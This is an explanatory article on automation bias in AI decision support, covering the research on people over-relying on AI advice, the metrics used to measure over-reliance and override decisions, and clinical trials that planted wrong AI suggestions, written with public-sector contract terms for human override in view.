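# Automation bias in AI decision support, and contract terms that let public staff override AI systems

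## What automation bias is and how decision support works

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, after watching pilots follow faulty computer prompts in flight simulators. It can arise whenever a person makes decisions using a machine's recommendations. Hospitals and public agencies often choose that arrangement, partly so that a person is still responsible for the result.

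In AI decision support, an AI system gives a score, label, alert or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, contrasts this with older clinical instruments such as laboratory analysers, which supply a reading for the doctor to interpret. A decision-support system supplies an interpretation, so its output enters the doctor's reasoning much closer to the conclusion.

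### From data to decision

In breast screening, an AI model trained on earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) suggests a category for new ones on BI-RADS, the standard scale on which radiologists report how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologist sees the images and the suggestion, then records her own category, which is the one that takes effect. A 2 (a benign finding) sends the woman back to routine screening, while a 4 (suspicious) normally leads to a biopsy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment on this set-up, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms and attached a deliberately wrong category to 12 of them.

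A benefits agency that scores claims for fraud risk follows the same sequence. The system takes the claim form, the payment history and perhaps tax records, and produces a score, say 87 out of 100. Claims above a threshold set by the agency go to a caseworker, who reads the file and decides whether to pay, hold the money or open an investigation. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) calls this partial automation, with an "official in the loop", and identifies it as the setting in which automation bias matters most for government decisions. The caseworker is in one respect worse placed than the radiologist, who can look at the mammogram again, because evidence of fraud or honesty may lie outside the file. The agency may also pay claims below the threshold without anyone reading them.

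People choose which decisions to support with an algorithm, how to build and deploy it, and what the organisation does with the output (Meyer, 2024). Whoever set the fraud threshold had already decided roughly how many honest claimants would be questioned.

Overriding an AI output means deciding the case differently from it. Laws and contracts often also use two narrower terms, "disregard" and "reverse". Disregarding an output means not taking it into account, and reversing it means undoing its effect, for instance by releasing a payment that was stopped because of a high score. A circuit breaker is a control that stops the whole system, for every case at once. Human oversight means all the arrangements through which named people monitor an AI system and can correct, ignore or stop it.

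### Errors in both directions

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as when a caseworker stops an honest claimant's payments because of a high score. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour that the software did not mark.

Researchers who study AI advice more often use the terms "over-reliance", for accepting wrong advice, and "under-reliance", for rejecting correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead to disuse. Researchers also study "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake keep discounting its advice even though it outperforms them.

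Overriding the system is therefore not good in itself. A caseworker who overrode every high fraud score would never over-rely on the system, but would let through all the fraud it had caught. Any fair test has to count both the wrong outputs people catch and the right ones they accept.

Over-reliance describes what happened, and automation bias is one explanation of it, which only fits if contrary evidence was available. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) give the example of a pilot who shows automation bias by following a wrong navigation instruction that his instruments plainly contradict. If nothing contradicted the instruction, the pilot would just have bad information. They also exclude people whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. By that standard, an agency that shows its caseworkers a score but no file has a badly designed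 process, and it would be a mistake to attribute the caseworkers' errors to automation bias. Alberdi (2009) similarly objected that the word "over-reliance" suggests a cause, and so steers organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

### Complacency, anchoring and biased models

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which in human-factors research means that people supervising an automated process detect its malfunctions less often than people doing the work by hand. Jovchevski and colleagues address the overlap by dividing automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which looks much like complacency, the user never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine. In the strong form, the user has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A reminder to check the evidence can therefore help only with the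 weak form.

Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information influences a later judgment, whether or not the information is relevant or comes from a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both anchoring and automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction. The experts' final estimates depended nearly as much on the AI's figure as on their own earlier one, and this partial shift towards the AI's figure is anchoring. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the AI, which the researchers counted as automation bias. The experts did better overall with the AI than without it.

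Model bias is a fault in the system, whoever uses it. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk, and the officer knows that its training data contained too few gig workers. The skewed label is model bias, and if the officer defers to it anyway, that is automation bias. A fraud score could go wrong in the same way. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes this problem in hiring software, where a deferential reviewer can pass on the model's bias or make it worse. Fixing the model would not remove automation bias, because even an unbiased model makes mistakes that someone has to notice.

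### Cockpit origins

Concern about automation bias predates the term. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. In the following decade, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to measure the consequences. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

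Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the definition that researchers still cite, which attributes automation bias errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

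None of this showed that people would have caught the same problems without the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

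| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row matters most because both groups faced identical events and only one group had come to expect an announcement. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these six events at 65%, but the mean in the table implies 59%, which matches the 41% error rate in Aviation Today's article on the published paper.) The 65% for wrong instructions is weaker evidence because nobody without an aid could make that error, so there is no comparison group. Students who had the aid still performed better over the whole session.

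The students had also understood the warning. On average they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated its reliability but still followed it. The students were earning course credit and had nothing at stake, and each faced only six planted errors. But the pilots with the false fire alert were professionals, and they behaved in much the same way.

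### Why people defer

Skitka and Mosier explained automation bias mainly as a way to save effort. Checking takes attention and the machine is usually right, so accepting its output becomes a shortcut like any other. On this account, people can defer to computers without thinking highly of them, which fits the students' low estimates of the aid.

A rival account, given in Aviation Today's article on the 1999 study, is that people tend to conform to authority figures and often see computers as authorities, especially because they assume the computer is smarter than they are. The best evidence for this that Jovchevski and colleagues cite is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants played a game and decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among participants who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and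 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. But in a study by Gaube and colleagues of medical advice, all of it written by humans, bad advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount whether or not it carried an AI label. The source of advice probably matters in some settings and not in others.

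Shared responsibility may also contribute to automation bias. People put in less effort in a group than alone, and they seem to treat a computer as a member of the group. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for following wrong instructions. But they answered that question after the session, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. People can also defer to a tool without being biased, to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk.

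Finally, some advice is hard to verify. Early researchers tied automation bias to multitasking, but later researchers also found it in people with a single task and suspected that the difficulty of checking the output was a cause. This explanation would also help reconcile the first two accounts. Skitka and colleagues found that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when the contrary information was easy to see. When people had to look for that information, effort and attention mattered more. If that holds outside the laboratory, the caseworker with the fraud score is at greater risk of automation bias, because each check may require a phone call or a request for documents.

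### AI tools and the question for buyers

Most of the early work on automation bias concerned fixed checklists and alarms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that drew on advisers from over 30 countries, concludes that the bias persists with AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. These results give some support to both the effort account and the authority account. The size and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The report is more cautious about remedies because several proposals come from work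 on older automation, their usefulness depends heavily on context, and researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

Meanwhile, public bodies are buying these systems. The public body (the buyer) can write safeguards into its contract with the company that provides the system (the supplier), often by adapting model clauses, which are ready-made terms published for this purpose. Two common safeguards are that staff should be aware of automation bias and should have the power to override the system. These are meant to keep a person in control, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias erodes that control. The legal scholar Ben Green has argued that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

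The early experiments give buyers some reason to doubt that a clause on awareness or a power to override will change what staff do when the system is wrong. Students in the 1999 study were free to ignore the aid, but on average they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka compared kinds of training among 144 students. Those who learned about automation bias and its two errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference.

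## How over-reliance is measured

Skitka and her colleagues knew which of the aid's instructions were wrong because they had planted the errors, so they could report that students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. To show that advice caused a mistake, a researcher also has to know what the person would have decided without it. Studies of over-reliance differ mainly in how they establish these two facts, and some establish only one. The same behaviour can produce an over-reliance rate of 4% or 60%, depending on the formula.

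### Study designs

In the simplest design, people see the case and the AI's advice at the same time and then decide. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 68 clinicians this way, 59 of them nurses. Each clinician read 21 short fictional patient descriptions and was asked to accept or reject an AI recommendation for each. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Half of the clinicians had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those 50, the clinicians accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

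The clinicians did not give their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some of the 374 acceptances may have come from people who would have made the same mistake without it. A comparison group working without advice would show the average rate of such mistakes, but not which clinicians in the advised group would have made them anyway in a given case.

Many researchers instead have people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this sequence with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The method comes from older research on how people use each other's advice, and it is now the norm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind and four showed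 the advice from the start, including two that did both.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may change how they treat that advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. An experiment that collects people's own answers first could therefore understate over-reliance in an office where caseworkers see the fraud score as soon as they open a file.

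Researchers can add planted errors, which are deliberately wrong AI outputs, to either design, because a good system makes too few mistakes to study. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant has to work through about 200 cases to see ten errors. But a test with many errors may put people on their guard. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the recommendations were wrong, and the clinicians learned after every case whether they had decided correctly. Clinicians in daily practice work under very different conditions. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that complacency is a particular risk with highly reliable systems, whose few errors may go unnoticed.

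Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by using real outputs from a classifier that was right 86% of the time, selected so that half were wrong. The computational pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model and kept whatever mistakes it made.

The remaining source is logs from live use, which record the AI's output and the final decision. Unlike most experiments, they cover real staff making decisions that have real consequences. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were crowd workers or other lay people, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. However, a log normally contains neither the right answer nor the answer the official would have given without the AI.

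Asking people how much they rely on a system cannot replace any of these designs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

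### One hundred cases and several rates

Suppose an official must decide whether to pay or investigate each of 100 claims. She first answers alone and is right in 75 cases. The AI is right in 85. Their answers overlap as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's first answer right | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Official's first answer wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

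She then sees the AI's answers. In the 20 cases where only the AI is right, she switches to its answer 14 times and keeps her wrong answer six times. In the 10 cases where only she is right, she keeps her answer six times and switches to the wrong one four times. Where the two agree, she changes nothing. She finishes with 65 + 14 + 6 = 85 right decisions, ten more than she got alone and the same number as the AI alone.

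Whether she over-relies on the AI is harder to state in one number. Most published measures are simple fractions, but they have different denominators.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate of wrong advice | Final answers that match a wrong AI answer ÷ all wrong AI answers | 9 ÷ 15 = 60% |
| Right-to-wrong switches, as a share of all cases | Switches from a right answer to a wrong AI answer ÷ all cases | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |
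| The same, as a share of disagreements | The same switches ÷ cases where the first answer and the AI's differ | 4 ÷ 30 = 13% |
| The same, as a share of opportunities | The same switches ÷ cases where the person is first right and the AI wrong | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Switch rate | All switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
| Override rate | Final answers that differ from the AI's ÷ all cases | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% |

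The 60% acceptance rate includes the five cases in which the official and the AI were both wrong from the start. She ended up with the AI's wrong answer in those cases, but the AI did not cause her error. They should count towards a measure of how many AI errors get through human review, but not towards a measure of how often the AI misled her.

The 4% rate looks reassuring largely because it includes 90 cases in which the official could not have made this mistake. The rate would also fall if the AI became more accurate, even if the official became no better at noticing its errors. The share of opportunities (40%) avoids this problem, but it is based on only ten cases.

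Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often report agreement with the AI or the switch rate, and they point out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. For example, the switch rate counts all 18 of the official's switches, even though 14 of them were improvements.

### Paired measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that go together. Both leave out the cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because an unchanged answer there could reflect either self-reliance or reliance on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. The remaining cases give:

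Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right AI advice ÷ cases where the person is first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong AI advice ÷ cases where the person is first right and the AI wrong

The official scores 14 ÷ 20 = 70% on relative AI reliance and 6 ÷ 10 = 60% on relative self-reliance. A perfect score is 100% on both. She therefore under-relies on the AI in 30% of the cases where she should have switched to its advice, and over-relies on it in 40% of the cases where she should have kept her own answer.

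Either score alone can mislead, since someone who never changes an answer has perfect relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which some of the AI's explanations included examples. Relative AI reliance was higher with these than with explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation at all. The first result alone would have made the examples look like a success.

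Both scores are also needed to interpret the hotel-review experiment. Participants who received advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. This means they gave up their own right answers 28% of the time when the advice was wrong, and their own wrong answers 30% of the time when the advice was right. These similar rates look more like a general reluctance to change an answer than an ability to spot bad advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could tell when advice was wrong. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, the corresponding rates were 31% and 39%, a modest sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

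Schemmer and colleagues set a separate test for whether reliance is appropriate overall. The person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. Neither group in their experiment passed, and the official with 85 right decisions would also fail.

### Weight of advice and the pathology study

Some advice is a number, and people can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

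Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an official first puts the chance of fraud at 40%, the AI puts it at 80% and she settles on 60%, she has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points towards the advice, so the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

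Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

Normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. This prevents extreme values but hides whether the official moved towards the AI's estimate or away from it. If she reacted to the AI's 80% by lowering her estimate from 40% to 20%, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, but the normalised weight would be 0.25, which would look like mild reliance.

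Giving advice a high weight can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational if it is well intended and independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way, although one study of algorithmic advice found about 45%, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI found 54%.

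That is a good reason to measure anchoring separately from automation bias, as the pathology study did. Its 28 experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. In 38 of these, the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, which gives the 7% rate of automation bias. The other 29 switches corrected an expert's error. Like the 4% in the example of the official, the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, so the rate among cases where the AI could have misled an expert must be higher. An earlier review found rates between 6% and 11% across medical specialties.

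To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction, and the mean normalised weight of advice was 0.51.

A count of right-to-wrong switches alone would have missed the effect of time pressure. The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown and half without it, and made 19 such switches in each set of 280 estimates. But the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown. Their estimates in the 19 cases were also less accurate, off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

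The results also depend on what counts as an error. The AI reduced the experts' average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong to do so 38 times and right 29 times. The second measure probably matters more to an agency that acts only on whether a fraud score exceeds a threshold.

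The study had no group that made both sets of estimates without the AI. Tumour-cell estimates vary a lot, so an expert looking at the same image two weeks later might have crossed the threshold anyway. The normalised weight is above zero after almost any change of estimate, whatever caused it. The AI's weight in the model has a similar problem, because the prediction and the expert's second estimate both tend to follow the true value. The 7% and the 0.44 therefore probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat, and a second unaided reading would show by how much.

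### Relying too much or in the wrong cases

An official who accepts a lot of wrong advice from an AI may be following it too often overall, or she may be following it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

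They define the reliance level as the probability that a person ends with the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

Reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

The official followed the AI in 18 of 30 disagreements, so her reliance level is 60%. Guo and colleagues compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case file and both answers, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can give some errors more weight than others. With one point for each right decision, the example produces four scores:

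- The baseline is 85, from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here that is the AI.
- The benchmark is 95, from choosing correctly between the two answers in every case. The five cases in which both were wrong are lost.
- An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI in only 18 of the 30 disagreements would score 93. She would take 18 of the AI's 20 right answers and all ten of the official's (65 + 18 + 10).
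- The official herself scored 85.

By working together, the official and the AI could have gained at most 10 points, the gap between baseline and benchmark, but she gained none. Guo and colleagues use the term reliance loss for the part of this shortfall caused by the wrong level of reliance, here (95 − 93) ÷ 10 = 20%. The rest, (93 − 85) ÷ 10 = 80%, is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

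An ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. By this definition, the official slightly under-relies on the AI, even though she accepted 60% of its wrong answers. A general warning to be more sceptical could make her results worse. A way to tell which of the AI's answers to doubt would help her much more.

The benchmark of 95 is an upper limit, since it assumes the file always contains enough information to show who is right. When it does not, part of the discrimination loss is unavoidable. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, which supported the same conclusions about the experiments they reanalysed.

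One of those experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. The participants did better than either the AI or people alone, but they followed the AI more often than was ideal. The researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that this excess reliance lowered performance very little, and that nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the human answers. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy did better there than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer, mainly because they chose better when to follow it.

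### When overriding helps

Whether human review improves on the AI alone depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the official correctly overrides, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. The final decision is right either because the AI was right and she left its answer alone, or because the AI was wrong and she corrected it:

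Final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone would score *a*. Subtracting that from both sides leaves a gain of (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, so overriding helps only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

To be more accurate than the AI, she must correct more errors than she introduces. In the example, *a* is 0.85, *c* is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40 and *w* is 6 ÷ 85, or about 0.07. Both sides of the inequality equal 0.06, so she only matches the AI.

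Now suppose that the supplier improves the AI to 95% and the official behaves as before. Final accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − 6/85) + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 90%. That is five points better than before but five points worse than the AI alone, because in every 100 cases she corrects two errors and wrongly overrides nearly seven right answers. Even if she caught every error (*c* at 100%), with *w* unchanged she would reach only 93%. To match the AI alone at her present rate of catching errors, she would have to cut her wrong overrides from about 7% of right answers to about 2%.

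The condition also gives a break-even accuracy for the AI, *c* ÷ (*c* + *w*), above which a given pattern of overriding does harm. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones, which puts the break-even point at about 75%, or 79% if missing answers are excluded. Their overriding was useful because fewer than half of the recommendations were right. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, the same pattern would have lowered accuracy. The estimate also favours overriding, because it assumes that every clinician who rejected a wrong diagnosis would have found the right one.

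A value of 40% for *c* is realistic in at least some tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In practice, *c* and *w* are unlikely to stay fixed as an AI improves. If people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, as AHRQ warns, *c* will fall. Staff might also learn to leave right answers alone, which would lower *w*, but in the example *w* would have to drop by about 70% to break even. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that when AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats humans and AI working together. The break-even condition shows how that can happen, but not that it must. The participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did improve on the AI,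 but the researchers had deliberately chosen an AI about as accurate as people.

Counting every error equally may also be wrong. If the official's corrections mostly prevent missed cancers, and her own errors mostly cause unnecessary follow-up appointments, she could be doing good even with a lower total score. At 95% AI accuracy, each error she corrects would have to matter about 3.4 times as much as each right answer she wrongly changes for her to do good overall. A buyer can ask doctors or caseworkers whether a ratio like that is plausible for their decisions.

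All these formulas assume that each case has one right answer and that the person either accepts or rejects the AI's advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care clinicians who often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part or delayed acting on it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue more broadly that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a clinical system is useful. The objection is weaker for a decision such as whether to stop a payment, where the official has to choose one or the other.

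### Automation bias or misinformation

Many experiments compare people who received wrong AI advice with people who received correct AI advice. One example is a trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Responding to it, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that a difference between such groups may show only the effect of misinformation, whatever its source. A colleague's wrong note or a textbook error might mislead a doctor just as easily.

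The comparison's second weakness is that it combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 85% of cases correctly with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. If they would reach 75% with no advice, wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 points and right advice raises it by 10. If they would reach only 62% unaided, wrong advice lowers it by 2 points and right advice raises it by 23. A control group with no advice would distinguish these situations.

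An experiment that only gives people right and wrong AI advice cannot show whether they defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. It needs two more groups, which receive the same right and wrong advice in the same words but labelled as coming from a human expert. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points under either label, people are deferring to advice in general. If it lowers accuracy by 15 points under the AI label and five under the human one, the extra ten points are evidence that people defer more when they think the advice comes from an AI. Gaube and colleagues varied the label on medical advice and found no clear gap of this kind.

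Part of this objection applies less to experiments in which people answer first, because they show that the person had the right answer and then gave it up. But these experiments also need a comparison with advice from a human before anyone can attribute the switch to automation. The 1999 flight-simulator experiment had a stronger design for omission errors. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students without it did, and a wrong message could not have caused this because the aid had given no message.

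The objection that people defer to any confident advice, not just a computer's, matters to a public buyer more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm. A claimant who wrongly loses a payment is no better off if the caseworker would have believed a colleague just as readily. But if the objection is right, a warning about computers in particular may not address the cause, and better ways of checking the advice would be more useful.

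### What an override log can show

An agency with a live system usually has one figure to hand, which is how often staff override it. For a yes-or-no decision, the override rate is made up of the same three quantities as before:

Override rate = *aw* + (1 − *a*)*c*

One observed number cannot determine three unknown ones. Suppose that staff override 2% of outputs. Each row below is consistent with that figure.

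| AI accuracy | AI errors corrected, per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled, per 100 cases | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 98 | 100% |
| 85% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 87% |
| 98% | 0 of 2 | 2 of 98 | 96% |

The staff in the top row catch every error, those in the middle row let through 13 errors in every 100 cases, and those in the bottom row only introduce errors. An agency therefore can't tell from a low override rate whether staff over-rely on the AI unless it also knows how often the AI is wrong. Even knowing that the AI is 98% accurate would not let it tell the top row from the bottom one. A high override rate isn't proof of careful checking either, because the overrides may be mistakes.

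The agency can learn more by finding out the right answer in a sample of cases. Checking only overridden cases is enough to test the break-even condition, by seeing whether good overrides outnumber bad ones. In the example of the official, the agency would find six of each. To measure over-reliance, it must also check cases where staff accepted the AI's output, because those contain the uncorrected errors. The sample should include cases the system never flagged, or the agency will miss omission errors. The reviewers should decide without seeing the AI's output, so that it does not influence them as well.

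Such a sample can be expensive if the AI is accurate, because the agency must check many cases to find enough errors. Among 200 randomly chosen cases, an AI with 95% accuracy would make about ten errors. If staff corrected four of them, the best estimate of *c* would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. The agency can plant errors to get more test cases, provided that it withdraws them before they affect anyone.

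## What trials with clinicians have found

### Planted errors in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested the BI-RADS categories they were shown, but no such system existed. They first read 10 mammograms with only correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the supposed system, and then 40 with 12 deliberately wrong suggestions. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

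| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but still got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

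The 60-point drop in the first row overstates the damage from wrong advice. The radiologists never read these mammograms without suggestions, so the drop also includes any help they got from the right ones. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Wrong suggestions can evidently mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but a hospital can't predict from these percentages how often this will happen in routine screening.

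In two other experiments, the same people read images with and without AI, which gives a better estimate of the advice's effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

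The other experiment, which Sánchez reviews, concerned omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is good evidence that when an AI fails to flag a tumour, people can miss one they would otherwise have found, although it comes from only ten readers and images chosen to include many AI errors.

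Experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias, but not every study that reports this has enough data to show it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians each assess the records of four children, two with an AI tool that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. These percentages fit the study's other results only if the trainees made four such decisions and the trained clinicians six.

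### The trial with AI-trained physicians

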